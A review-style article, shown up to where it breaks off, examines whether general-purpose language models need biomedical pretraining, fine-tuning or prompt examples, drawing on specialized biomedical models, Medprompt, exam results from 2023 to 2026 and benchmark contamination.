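# Do general-purpose language models need biomedical training data?

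## What the question asks, and the specialized models that came first

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, train on a wide range of text, mostly from the web, and are not built for any one field. Specialized models either train mainly on text from one field or get extra training on it. In medicine and biology, that text is mostly research articles, but it can also include clinical notes, which staff write in patients' records and hospitals mostly keep private.

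From 2019 onward, researchers built specialized biomedical models because the general-purpose models of the time performed poorly on biomedical text. By 2023, general-purpose models with no extra medical training were passing the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Researchers have disagreed since then about whether biomedical training data is still worth its cost. The answer matters to hospitals that must choose between renting a general-purpose model and training their own. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "need", because developers can use biomedical text at several points in a model's life.

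### How developers train and adapt a language model

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Early biomedical models had about 110 million parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. In models of the GPT type, the program goes through a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BioGPT*, write the goal as

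$$\min\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log P(s_j \mid s_{j-1},\dots,s_1)$$

Here *D* is the collection of passages, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in passage *i*, and *P* is the probability that the model gave to the actual token *s<sub>j</sub>* after the tokens before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 to the passage's total, and one that it gave 1% adds about 4.6, so poorly predicted tokens dominate the sum. BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead learns to predict blanked-out tokens, about 15% of the text, from the words on both sides. Neither method needs human labels because the correct answers are already in the text, which is why pretraining can run on billions of words.

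Continued pretraining takes an already pretrained model and trains it further on text from one field, using the same kind of text prediction. The alternative is to pretrain a new model from scratch on that field's text alone. Biomedical researchers have debated the two methods for years and still do. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) describe this as a central debate in their field and introduce new biomedical BERT-type models built by continued pretraining.

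Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, but it uses examples of the task or behavior the developer wants. One example might pair a radiology report and a question about it with the correct answer. In medicine, experts usually have to write the answers, so the sets of examples tend to be small.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user gives the model a question, either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or after a few of them (few-shot). Retrieval also works through the prompt. A search program finds relevant documents, such as a current treatment guideline, and adds them to the prompt. One reason to use retrieval is that a model's training text stops at some date while medicine keeps changing. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) warn that Google's own medical model could therefore give answers that reflect past scientific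 consensus. Clinical AI products, which companies sell or offer to clinicians, usually combine a language model with retrieval.

### Four senses of "need"

To say that a model needs biomedical data can therefore mean any of four things:

1. Biomedical text in general pretraining: the broad collection must contain some biomedical writing, among everything else.
2. Extra biomedical pretraining: the developer must continue pretraining on biomedical text, or pretrain mainly on such text from the start.
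3. Fine-tuning on biomedical examples: the developer must train the model on medical questions with answers, labeled notes or similar material.
4. Biomedical material at the time of use: someone must put medical examples or documents into the prompt.

Later sections refer to these four senses, and much of the evidence bears on only one or two of them.

The first is the easiest to overlook, because the term "general-purpose" wrongly suggests training without medical text. GPT-Neo, an early general-purpose model, trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text that includes abstracts and full articles from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. The whole Pile is only eight times the size of its PubMed parts, according to Stanford CRFM (2022), a Stanford University center for research on large models. Singhal and colleagues think it likely that the pretraining text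 of PaLM, Google's general-purpose model, also included a significant amount of medical content. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret, so outsiders can only guess at its medical content. So when a general-purpose model passes a medical exam with no further training, the result is evidence that the exam doesn't require extra biomedical pretraining or fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether a model could pass after training on text with no medicine in it.

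The fourth sense is also easy to overlook. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) present Medprompt, a prompting method for GPT-4, and stress that nothing in it is specific to medicine. For each test question, though, the method searches a set of training questions for the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt, along with their correct answers and explanations that GPT-4 wrote. On a medical test, those are medical questions. The model's parameters never change, so this is not fine-tuning, but it does use biomedical examples.

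In any of the first three senses, "biomedical data" may mean published biomedical writing or clinical notes. Published writing is edited and grammatical, while clinical notes are full of fragments, local abbreviations and half-structured lists, so training on one may help little with the other.

### Why researchers built specialized models

Six models come up again and again in this literature. They differ in where their developers started and in what they added.

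| Model | Starting point | Biomedical training material | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT (2019) | BERT | 18 billion words of PubMed abstracts and full articles | 110 million |
| PubMedBERT (2020) | From scratch | 14 million PubMed abstracts | 110 million |
| BioGPT (2022) | From scratch | 15 million PubMed abstracts | 347 million |
| BioMedLM (2022) | From scratch | 34.6 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts and articles | 2.7 billion |
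| GatorTron (2022) | From scratch | 82 billion words of clinical notes, plus PubMed | Up to 8.9 billion |
| Med-PaLM (2023) | Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned to follow instructions | A few example answers, chosen with clinicians | 540 billion |

The earliest reason for training specialized models was vocabulary. BERT was originally trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total, while PubMed's abstracts alone contain 4.5 billion. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) point out in *BioBERT* that biomedical writing is dense with names and terms (a gene such as BRCA1, a word such as "antimicrobial") that mostly specialists understand, and that its word frequencies are quite different from those in general text. Labeled data was also scarce. One set of biomedical questions they used for fine-tuning had 327 training examples, and the largest such set had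 618. The hope was that pretraining on plentiful unlabeled articles would leave the model less to learn from those few hundred examples.

Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, agreed with Lee and colleagues about the problem but objected to continuing from BERT. Before pretraining, developers fix the list of tokens that a model can use, about 30,000 in BERT's case. An algorithm builds the list from sample text by starting with single characters and joining the pieces that most often occur together, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in fragments. BERT's list came from Wikipedia and books, so it breaks "naloxone", the standard drug for reversing an opioid overdose, into *na-lo-xon-e*, and "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces. A model that continues from BERT inherits the list. Lee and colleagues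 had kept it so that other people's BERT software would still work and because fragments can in principle spell any word. Gu and colleagues, who built PubMedBERT, objected that a small model then uses part of its limited capacity to reassemble words. They added that borrowing from general text makes sense for a field with little text of its own, but biomedicine has over thirty million abstracts.

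BERT-type models are good at classifying and labeling text but cannot easily write it. Luo and colleagues built BioGPT to be a biomedical model that could.

By the time of BioMedLM, the case for specialized models had shifted from accuracy toward control. In *BioMedLM*, Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) object to large commercial models because of their fees, their secret training data, the risk that a company might withdraw the service, and above all the need to send patients' information over the internet. Their model can run on a laptop. These are reasons to want a small model that a hospital can run itself, and exam scores don't measure these advantages. But they are weaker reasons for biomedical pretraining than they used to be, because hospitals can now download general-purpose models such as Meta's Llama and run them in-house.

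GatorTron addressed a different problem, the shortage of clinical notes for training. Clinical notes contain protected health information, so few outsiders can train on them, and the largest earlier model of clinical notes had used only half a billion words. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had access to 290 million notes on about 2.5 million patients of the University of Florida's health system. They removed identifying details before training the model, which they describe in *A large language model for electronic health records*.

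Med-PaLM belongs on the list only loosely, because Singhal and colleagues did no extra biomedical pretraining. They lightly fine-tuned a very large general-purpose model with a handful of examples to make its long answers to patients' questions safer and more complete.

The computing needed to train these models varies widely. Lee and colleagues needed nearly 23 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for one version of BioBERT, while the largest GatorTron took about six days on 992 newer ones. Few developers publish what training cost. A recent exception is Lang1, a family of models that researchers at New York University trained from scratch on hospital notes mixed with web text. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the cost of renting computing for the one-billion-parameter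 version at roughly $180,000. That is far less than the budget of a leading general-purpose model, but enough that a hospital would want a reason to spend it.

### The licensing exam and MedQA

Results on the USMLE, which has three steps, undermined the case for specialization. Step 1 covers the sciences behind medicine, such as physiology, pathology and pharmacology. Step 2 tests the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 tests readiness to practice without supervision, and most candidates take it during residency, the hospital training that follows medical school.

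Researchers mostly use MedQA instead of the live exam. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American questions come from online practice exams for the USMLE, and English-language studies use only those. The test portion has 1,273 questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%; some studies use a harder version with five options. Researchers use a separate, larger portion to fine-tune models or to supply worked examples for prompts. A typical question describes a patient in a few sentences and asks for the diagnosis, the next step or the underlying mechanism. In one example from Nori and colleagues, a young marathon runner has rib pain on long runs, and the candidate must pick the muscle that would help a physician correct the problem. Because the questions are practice material,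 a MedQA percentage does not convert directly into a result on any of the three USMLE steps.

BioMedLM's developers had fine-tuned their model on MedQA's training questions before testing it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and researchers at Microsoft soon showed that it could comfortably pass USMLE-style tests with only a few worked examples in the prompt.

### The main positions

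Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, concluded that general-purpose models suffice for this kind of test. Several of them had helped to build PubMedBERT or BioGPT, and they say biomedical pretraining was an unambiguous advantage for the first generation of models, because those models were small and computing power was limited. But they dispute the assumption, still common in 2023, that a much larger model needs intensive medical training to match a specialist one. Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from work with Italian medical exams. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, they suggest that progress in general-purpose models may make biomedical pretraining unnecessary "in many specialized cases". Both groups argue against extra biomedical pretraining and fine-tuning, but neither claims that a model could do without biomedical text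 in its general pretraining.

In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that specialized training data is still useful for reading clinical notes. They ask what a reasonably equipped hospital should do if it wants, for example, to search a patient's past notes automatically. It could pretrain a model on its own notes, fine-tune a public general-purpose model, or prompt a very large one through a company's service. They caution that the recall of medical facts measured by exams may not carry over to parsing notes with garbled sentences and unexplained abbreviations. They also argue that pretraining is a large one-time expense, but that it makes every later use cheaper if it allows a smaller model to do the job. They acknowledge the risk that a model trained on hospital records will retain, and could reveal, private information about patients.

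Jiang and colleagues go further for hospital operations, which include predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days, how long a stay will last or whether an insurer will refuse a claim. They argue that web text poorly represents such outcomes, so enlarging a web-trained model will not teach it how a patient's notes relate to what happened next. They call for "in-domain pretraining, supervised finetuning, and evaluation beyond proxy benchmarks", where a proxy benchmark is a test, such as MedQA, that stands in for the work itself. Their claim is compatible with that of Nori and colleagues, since answering exam questions and forecasting readmissions are different tasks, and the two conflict only if someone generalizes a result on one task to all of medicine.

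Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to that extrapolation in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine*. They argue that poor choices of data, tasks and metrics, which are common in current comparisons, can produce misleading conclusions about how well a model would do in real care. If they are right, neither a high MedQA score nor a specialized model's lead on a benchmark can show whether specialized training is useful to hospitals.

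## How general models score on medical licensing, biology olympiad and surgical exams

Rising exam scores turned many researchers away from specialized training, and most of the improvement came within about a year. In late 2022, Flan-PaLM, the general-purpose model that Google turned into Med-PaLM, had the best MedQA score, at 67.6%. By November 2023 GPT-4 had scored above 90%, and by September 2026 the best models missed a handful of questions or none.

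### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023

Clinicians wrote worked examples for Flan-PaLM's prompts. To make Med-PaLM, Google had five clinicians prepare a small set of training examples and used them for prompt tuning. This light form of fine-tuning trains only a short string of numbers that goes before every prompt, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Google wanted better long answers, and the exam score hardly changed. The company later reported that Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA.

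Med-PaLM 2, which followed in 2023, reached 86.5%. This time Google fine-tuned the whole model, and the training data included parts of the benchmark datasets. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 19-point gain came from medical tuning, because Google also started from a newer general-purpose model, PaLM 2, and produced many of the answers with a prompting scheme that, as Nori and colleagues point out, called the model 44 times per question.

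Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested GPT-4 shortly after its release in March 2023, using deliberately plain prompts. The zero-shot prompt contained only a question and its answer options. The five-shot prompt also included five other questions with their answers, drawn at random from the same set. In both conditions, they raised the scores of the tokens for the option letters so much that the model could reply only with one of those letters and could not reason in writing.

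"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" reports GPT-4's results on official practice materials bought from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the USMLE. These results are therefore a better guide to performance on the real exam than MedQA scores are. Candidates must answer roughly 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass.

| Official practice set | Questions | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five-shot |
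|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE Self-Assessment | 2,173 | 49.1% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| USMLE Sample Exam | 376 | 56.9% | 84.3% | 86.7% |

GPT-4 passed every step on both sets with no examples in the prompt, and its lowest score was 80.7%. That is the cleanest early evidence against senses 3 and 4 of "need", at least for this exam, because the researchers did no fine-tuning and put no medical material in the prompt beyond the question. Adding five examples raised its scores by two or three points. GPT-3.5, the previous model, fell short of passing on both sets, so the gain came from whatever OpenAI changed between the two models. OpenAI has said only that GPT-4 was larger and trained on more data. One of the paper's five authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper describes GPT-4 as not specialized for medicine, but outsiders can't check how many medical questions OpenAI used when it fine-tuned GPT-4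 for general use.

About one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image, and the researchers gave GPT-4 only the text. With five-shot prompting, it still got 70% of those questions right on the Self-Assessment and 80% on the Sample Exam. One such question describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, and refers to a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 chose the usual cause of acid reflux, a valve that relaxes too often. When asked, it explained that the man's history pointed to that cause whatever the photograph showed. Some questions can therefore be answered by knowing which explanation is most common, and a model can learn that from general text about medicine.

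Google had not released its medical models, so the researchers could not run them on the official materials. They could compare them with GPT-4 only on public benchmarks such as MedQA. With five examples and a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA, five points below Med-PaLM 2. In mid-2023 it was still reasonable to think that medical tuning helped.

### How Medprompt works

In November 2023, mostly the same group returned to GPT-4 to test how much its performance could improve through better prompting alone. They developed Medprompt, which has a preparation stage and an answering stage.

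In preparation, GPT-4 works through MedQA's training questions, writing out its reasoning for each one before picking an answer. If the answer matches the official key, the program stores the question, the reasoning and the answer. Otherwise it discards the question, since reasoning that led to a wrong answer is probably bad. This filter is imperfect because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A smaller model turns each stored question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meaning close together.

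When a test question arrives, the program embeds it in the same way and looks for the five stored questions closest to it. It measures distance by the angle between the two lists of numbers:

$$\text{dist}(v_q, v_Q) = 1 - \frac{\langle v_q, v_Q\rangle}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_Q\rVert}$$

Here *v<sub>Q</sub>* is the embedding of the test question and *v<sub>q</sub>* is that of a stored question. The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A test question about rib pain would tend to retrieve solved questions about ribs, muscles or running injuries. The prompt contains the five solved questions, each with the reasoning GPT-4 wrote for it, followed by the test question.

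GPT-4 then answers the test question five times. The program shuffles the options before each attempt because language models tend to pick certain positions, such as option A, regardless of content. The final answer is the one GPT-4 picks most often, so an answer it picks only when that answer is listed first is unlikely to be chosen.

On MedQA this procedure scored 90.2%. Nori and colleagues got 90.6% from a costlier version with twenty examples and eleven attempts. Their headline comparison is with Med-PaLM 2, and it is easy to reproduce. Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the questions wrong and Medprompt 9.8%, and

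$$\frac{13.5 - 9.8}{13.5} \approx 0.27$$

which is a 27% cut in errors. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions that comes to about 125 wrong answers instead of 172. Medprompt also needed five calls to the model per question, against as many as 44. Across the nine medical benchmarks in the study, it beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight and tied on one. Some of the leads were thin. On PubMedQA, a set of 500 questions about research abstracts, 82.0% against 81.8% is a difference of one question.

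To check whether they had tuned their prompting to the test questions, the researchers set aside a random fifth of each benchmark at the start and did not look at it until the method was final. Average accuracy was 91.3% on the hidden fifth and 90.6% on the rest, so there is no sign of such tuning. The check cannot show whether the questions were in GPT-4's pretraining data, which the researchers said they could not rule out.

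Medprompt involves no fine-tuning, but its examples are MedQA training questions with official answers that people had to write, so every prompt depends on medical material in sense 4 of "need".

The study includes tests of each part. Written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points, while adding examples to the prompt and shuffling with a vote each added 2.2. The researchers warn that these numbers depend on the order in which they added the parts. In another test, they used the same five examples for every question, with GPT-4's own reasoning and no voting, and got 86.9%. If voting adds 2.2 points, choosing examples similar to each question instead of using the same five added only about one. The medical examples seem to have added perhaps three points in total, about as much as five random examples added on the official practice exams.

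The same study gives some reason to doubt that the examples helped by supplying medical facts. Medprompt improved on a plain zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.1 points on the nine medical benchmarks and 7.3 points on eight other sets of exam questions, including electrical engineering, accounting, law and nursing. If it worked mainly by filling gaps in medical knowledge, it shouldn't help just as much with subjects like accounting. More likely, the examples show the model what an exam answer looks like and how much reasoning to do.

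GPT-4 scored 83.8% when the researchers gave it Med-PaLM 2's example prompts, in which clinicians had written the reasoning. That was three points less than it scored with examples it had explained itself. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's longer explanations may suit it better, or that the clinicians' explanations may rely on assumptions that don't hold for every question. There is little evidence yet for either suggestion.

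The comparison between GPT-4 and Google's tuned model shows that a group without access to GPT-4's parameters could overtake the best tuned model within months, using a method that takes few resources to set up. It can't show that tuning is useless, because the two models differ in far more than medical tuning. Nori and colleagues still think fine-tuning is worth exploring and may add to the effect of prompting.

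### Licensing exams in other countries

Researchers have tested general-purpose models on the licensing exams of many countries, though most of the attention went to American questions. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 such evaluations from 41 studies, covering ten exam systems and nine languages. Nearly all of the studies asked the questions zero-shot. The pooled accuracy for each model accounts for the size of each study and the differences between studies.

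| Model | Evaluations | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 56.3% |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 82.7% |
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing, with web search | 3 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 92.0% |
| o1 | 2 | 95.4% |

All but three of the sixteen models, two versions of GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama model, passed a 60% threshold. The figures for the strongest models come from only two evaluations each, so their order could easily change. The figure for Bing, which can search the web, has a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 93%, too wide to show whether retrieval helps.

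The GPT-4 result is the most reliable because it comes from 45 evaluations by many groups with no stake in the model, and it agrees with what Microsoft's researchers found on official American materials. All sixteen models are general-purpose, so the analysis can show that such models pass and keep improving, but not how they compare with specialized ones. Kasagga and colleagues wrongly describe DeepSeek-R1 as a retrieval-based model derived from GPT-4. It is a Chinese general-purpose model that does well because it reasons at length before answering, so its 92% should not count as evidence for retrieval.

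After adjusting for which model was tested, accuracy was about 8 points lower on exams in Chinese than on those in English, 7 points lower in Japanese and almost 7 points higher in German. Kasagga and colleagues suggest that Chinese and Japanese text may be scarce in the models' training data. If so, this would be a rare case in which exam scores are evidence about sense 1, the biomedical text within general training data. But a Chinese exam differs from an American one in content and difficulty as well as language, and the analysis can't separate these effects. Accuracy on Spanish and Polish exams was not significantly different from accuracy on English exams, even though both languages have far less text on the web than English.

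*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the sciences covered by Step 1 of the USMLE. Its results are especially relevant here because it included only commercial models that had not been trained, primed or fine-tuned for the study, and only zero-shot prompts in English. Pooled accuracy was 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 82% for GPT-4, and 90% for the OpenAI models from GPT-4o to o1. These results agree closely with the analysis by Kasagga and colleagues on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but less closely on DeepSeek-R1, which has a pooled accuracy of 86% here and 92% in their analysis.

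Model version alone explained about 55% of the variation between results, while whether a question set was probably available on the web explained less than 3%. GPT-4 and its successors scored 75% in pathology, compared with 83% or more in most other subjects. All of these averages are uncertain because the median question set had only 31 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by about three points, and because the researchers did not grade the quality of the studies.

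### Near-perfect scores in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, scores were approaching 100%. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search and answer service for doctors, announced that its system answered every question correctly on an official USMLE practice exam. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest general-purpose model at the time, scored 97% in the company's own evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. OpenEvidence attributes its score to six months of work on the underlying technology.

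Earlier that year, according to Fierce Healthcare, a University at Buffalo team reported that a clinical AI tool scored 95.1% on Step 3, compared with 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the literature, specialized tools repeatedly beat the general-purpose model of the day, and within months a new general-purpose model closes the gap or passes them.

The newest figures come from September 2026, when OpenEvidence released four models. It tested the strongest, Darwin, against three general-purpose models on 660 MedQA questions. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports the scores, which are in the last four rows of the table below, after those from 2022 and 2023.

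| System | Date | Medical tuning or examples | MedQA score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 2022 | Examples by clinicians | 67.6% | about 412 of 1,273 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | March 2023 | Five examples | 81.4% | about 237 of 1,273 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | Fine-tuning and examples | 86.5% | about 172 of 1,273 |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | November 2023 | Five similar examples | 90.2% | about 125 of 1,273 |
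| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Not reported | 99.1% | 6 of 660 |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Not reported | 99.2% | 5 of 660 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | Not reported | 99.7% | 2 of 660 |
| OpenEvidence's Darwin | September 2026 | Not reported | 100% | 0 of 660 |

The 2026 scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because OpenEvidence used only 660 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, and TechTarget's article does not explain how the company chose them. If it dropped questions with doubtful answer keys or references to missing images, rather than choosing at random, every model would score higher than on the full set. OpenEvidence also ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. In a separate comparison in *Nature Medicine*, the company's existing product scored 89.6% on licensing-exam questions and Google's Gemini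 scored 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

Even if all of the September scores are accurate, they can't rank the models. Suppose a model has some fixed probability *p* of getting a question of this kind wrong. The chance that it makes no mistake on 660 questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>660</sup>. To find the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5% and solve:

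$$(1-p)^{660} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/660} \approx 0.0045$$

A model that gets 0.45% of such questions wrong would still answer all 660 correctly one time in twenty. Darwin's perfect score is therefore compatible with an underlying error rate as high as Claude Fable 5's 0.30% (two errors in 660), or a little higher.

On the 660 MedQA questions, Darwin made no errors, Claude Fable 5 made two and GPT-5.6 Sol made six. Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5 could be luck, because if two equally good models make two errors between them, both errors fall on the same model half the time. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less likely to be luck, since six errors would all fall on one of two equally good models only about 3% of the time. Both comparisons assume that the answer key is correct, but MedQA's questions are unofficial practice material, so the key may contain mistakes. A single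 mistake in the key could account for one of Claude Fable 5's two errors, and would mean that Darwin had matched a wrong answer.

MedQA scores separated models when the best of them missed a third of the questions, but the best models now score too close to the maximum for that. Extra medical training might therefore still improve a model's medical knowledge without raising its MedQA score. However, the scores show no sign that a general-purpose model needs such training to answer questions of this type.

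### Biology olympiads

Biomedical training data covers more than medicine, and biology olympiads test general-purpose models on the underlying biology. These competitions for secondary-school students include questions on genetics, cell biology, ecology and other subjects that go well beyond the usual school syllabus.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the 2020 semifinal of the USA Biolympiad, the contest that selects the American team for the international event, and published the results in its March 2023 technical report. GPT-4 earned 87 of 150 points, which put it in the 99th to 100th percentile of students who had taken the exam. GPT-3.5 earned 43, which put it in the 31st to 33rd. People usually quote the percentile, which makes GPT-4 sound closer to perfect than it was. The exam is so hard that 58% of the points was enough to beat nearly every student who had qualified for it.

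Scores have since risen. *ScienceArena* (2026) is a set of thirteen olympiad-style exams in physics, chemistry and biology, marked point by point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 431 of 453 points in biology, or 95.1%, compared with 89.5% in physics and 86.3% in chemistry. The strongest models outscored the best human contestant on the International Biology Olympiad and in physics, but were still well short of the winner in chemistry.

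These exams may have been in the models' training data. *ScienceArena* marks which exams came out after each model, but warns that a later date can't rule out that the model was trained on the exam, because developers don't publish exact cutoff dates for the versions tested.

Language and question format still affected the scores of early-2025 models. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025) collects questions from Romanian biology olympiads and from the entrance exams of three Romanian medical universities. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on the olympiad questions, getting 70% right. It got 82% on the entrance exam in Brașov, where every question has one correct answer. On questions that can have several correct answers, it got 62% on the Timișoara exam and 42% on the Cluj exam. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell from 82% in Brașov to 30% in Cluj. Applicants take all three exams straight from school, so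 the drop has more to do with the difficulty of finding every correct option than with advanced biology. Cluj also has a reputation as the hardest of the three.

### Surgical and other specialist exams

Board exams certify doctors in a specialty after years of residency. They test a narrower field in more depth than the licensing exam, and less of the relevant text is on the open web. If general-purpose models needed specialist training for any exam, it should show in their board exam scores.

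In *Performance of Publicly Available Large Language Models on Internal Medicine Board-style Questions*, Tarabanis, Zahid and colleagues (2024) tested language models in the summer of 2023 on 240 questions from the American College of Physicians' study program. They used only questions released after January 2022, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, and checked by web search that they were not online. GPT-4 answered between 77.5% and 80.7% correctly, depending on how the researchers accessed it. The pass mark on the real exam was 64%, and doctors using the study program averaged 63.6%. Compared with those doctors, GPT-4 ranged from the 80th percentile in infectious disease to above the 99th in rheumatology.

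They also tested retrieval, which bears directly on sense 4. They cut *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, into overlapping passages of 750 characters. For each question, a program added the 90 most similar passages to the prompt. This raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 4.5–7.5%. The gain was somewhat larger than the gain from solved questions in the Medprompt study, but GPT-4 did not need it to pass. Part of the gain only made up for a loss, because the retrieval test used OpenAI's programming interface, where both models had done 3.2–5.3% worse than in their public chatbots.

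Early surgical results look similar. In 2023 neurosurgeons at Brown University gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a 500-question mock version of the American written board exam. GPT-4 scored 83.4% and GPT-3.5 73.4%, while people who used the question bank to study averaged 72.8%. The same group then tried 149 questions meant for the oral board, which asks candidates to manage a case. GPT-4 scored 82.6%, GPT-3.5 62.4% and Google's Bard 44.2%. The questions were multiple-choice, though, so the models never had to defend a plan to an examiner, which is the hard part of an oral exam.

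Surgeons at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 280 questions from Korea's general surgery board exams of 2020 to 2022. GPT-4 answered 76.4% correctly and GPT-3.5 46.8%. The gap of about 30 points is similar to the one between the two models on the American licensing materials.

Brendin Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues designed a more demanding test. They took 167 questions from a question bank that American surgical residents use and 112 from a second source, and asked GPT-4 each question both with its answer options and as an open question. On the first set, GPT-4 got 71.3% right with the options and 47.9% without them. On the second, it got 67.9% and 66.1%, so how much the options helped depended on the source. When the researchers repeated the questions GPT-4 had gotten wrong, it changed its answer on more than a third of them. A single run is thus a noisy measure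 of what a model knows, which is one reason Medprompt takes a vote among several answers.

All of these surgical results come from models that are long out of date. A more recent study, *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* (Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues, 2025), compared five general-purpose systems with Ortho GPT, a system built for orthopedics that runs on GPT-4o and draws on orthopedic textbooks, guidelines and question banks. In August 2025, the researchers tested all six systems zero-shot on 207 German-language questions from seven orthopedics exams for final-year medical students, each of which about 180 students had answered.

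Ortho GPT had the highest accuracy, but its lead over GPT-4o, the model it is built on, was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Any benefit from the orthopedic material was too small to detect with 207 questions. Pohlmann and colleagues still conclude that specialization matters, citing Ortho GPT's large leads over Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Those leads also reflect differences between the base models, so only the comparison with GPT-4o isolates the effect of the orthopedic material.

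Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. The reported p-value for Ortho GPT's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is so small that DeepSeek-R1 must have missed at least 116 questions that Ortho GPT answered correctly, which would put its score at 44% or lower. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 92% on the licensing exams in Kasagga and colleagues' meta-analysis. Something other than medical knowledge, perhaps the way the researchers matched its replies to the answer options, may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are 33 points apart in that meta-analysis but statistically identical here, with the same figures in one comparison after another.

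It is also unclear whether the study tests the need for biomedical training or for biomedical material supplied at the time of use. Pohlmann and colleagues call Ortho GPT fine-tuned, but people can use it through ChatGPT, where custom versions normally add instructions and reference files to an existing model without changing its parameters. If Ortho GPT works that way, its near-tie with GPT-4o is not evidence about fine-tuning. Ortho GPT's makers have not published the details that would settle this.

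## What a high exam score does not show

In OpenEvidence's September 2026 test, three general-purpose models answered at least 99% of 660 MedQA questions correctly. These scores probably reflect extensive medical knowledge, but the questions may also have appeared in the models' training data, or the models may be good at picking a listed answer that they could not have produced unaided. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations, mostly by looking for memorized questions and by altering familiar ones.

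### Contamination and how researchers look for it

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It usually happens by accident, because developers gather text from the web and people copy benchmarks there. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark quickly turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, where developers can't reliably filter them out. Restricting access to the questions helps only partly, since a model can also learn them by training on another model's output. MedQA is especially exposed because its American questions came from practice-exam websites.

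Contamination can raise the scores of specialized models as well as general-purpose ones. Many specialized models are built from general-purpose ones, so contamination in the original training data can affect them too. On PubMedQA, biomedical pretraining is itself a source of contamination. Each question comes from a PubMed abstract, and the prompt includes the abstract without its conclusion, which holds the answer. A model trained on PubMed, whether in an extra stage or through a general collection such as the Pile, has probably been trained on that conclusion.

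Without access to GPT-4's training data, Nori and colleagues could look for contamination in their March 2023 study only in what the model wrote. They cut each test question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half, and let it continue for the length of the second. They then compared the continuation with the real text:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}$$

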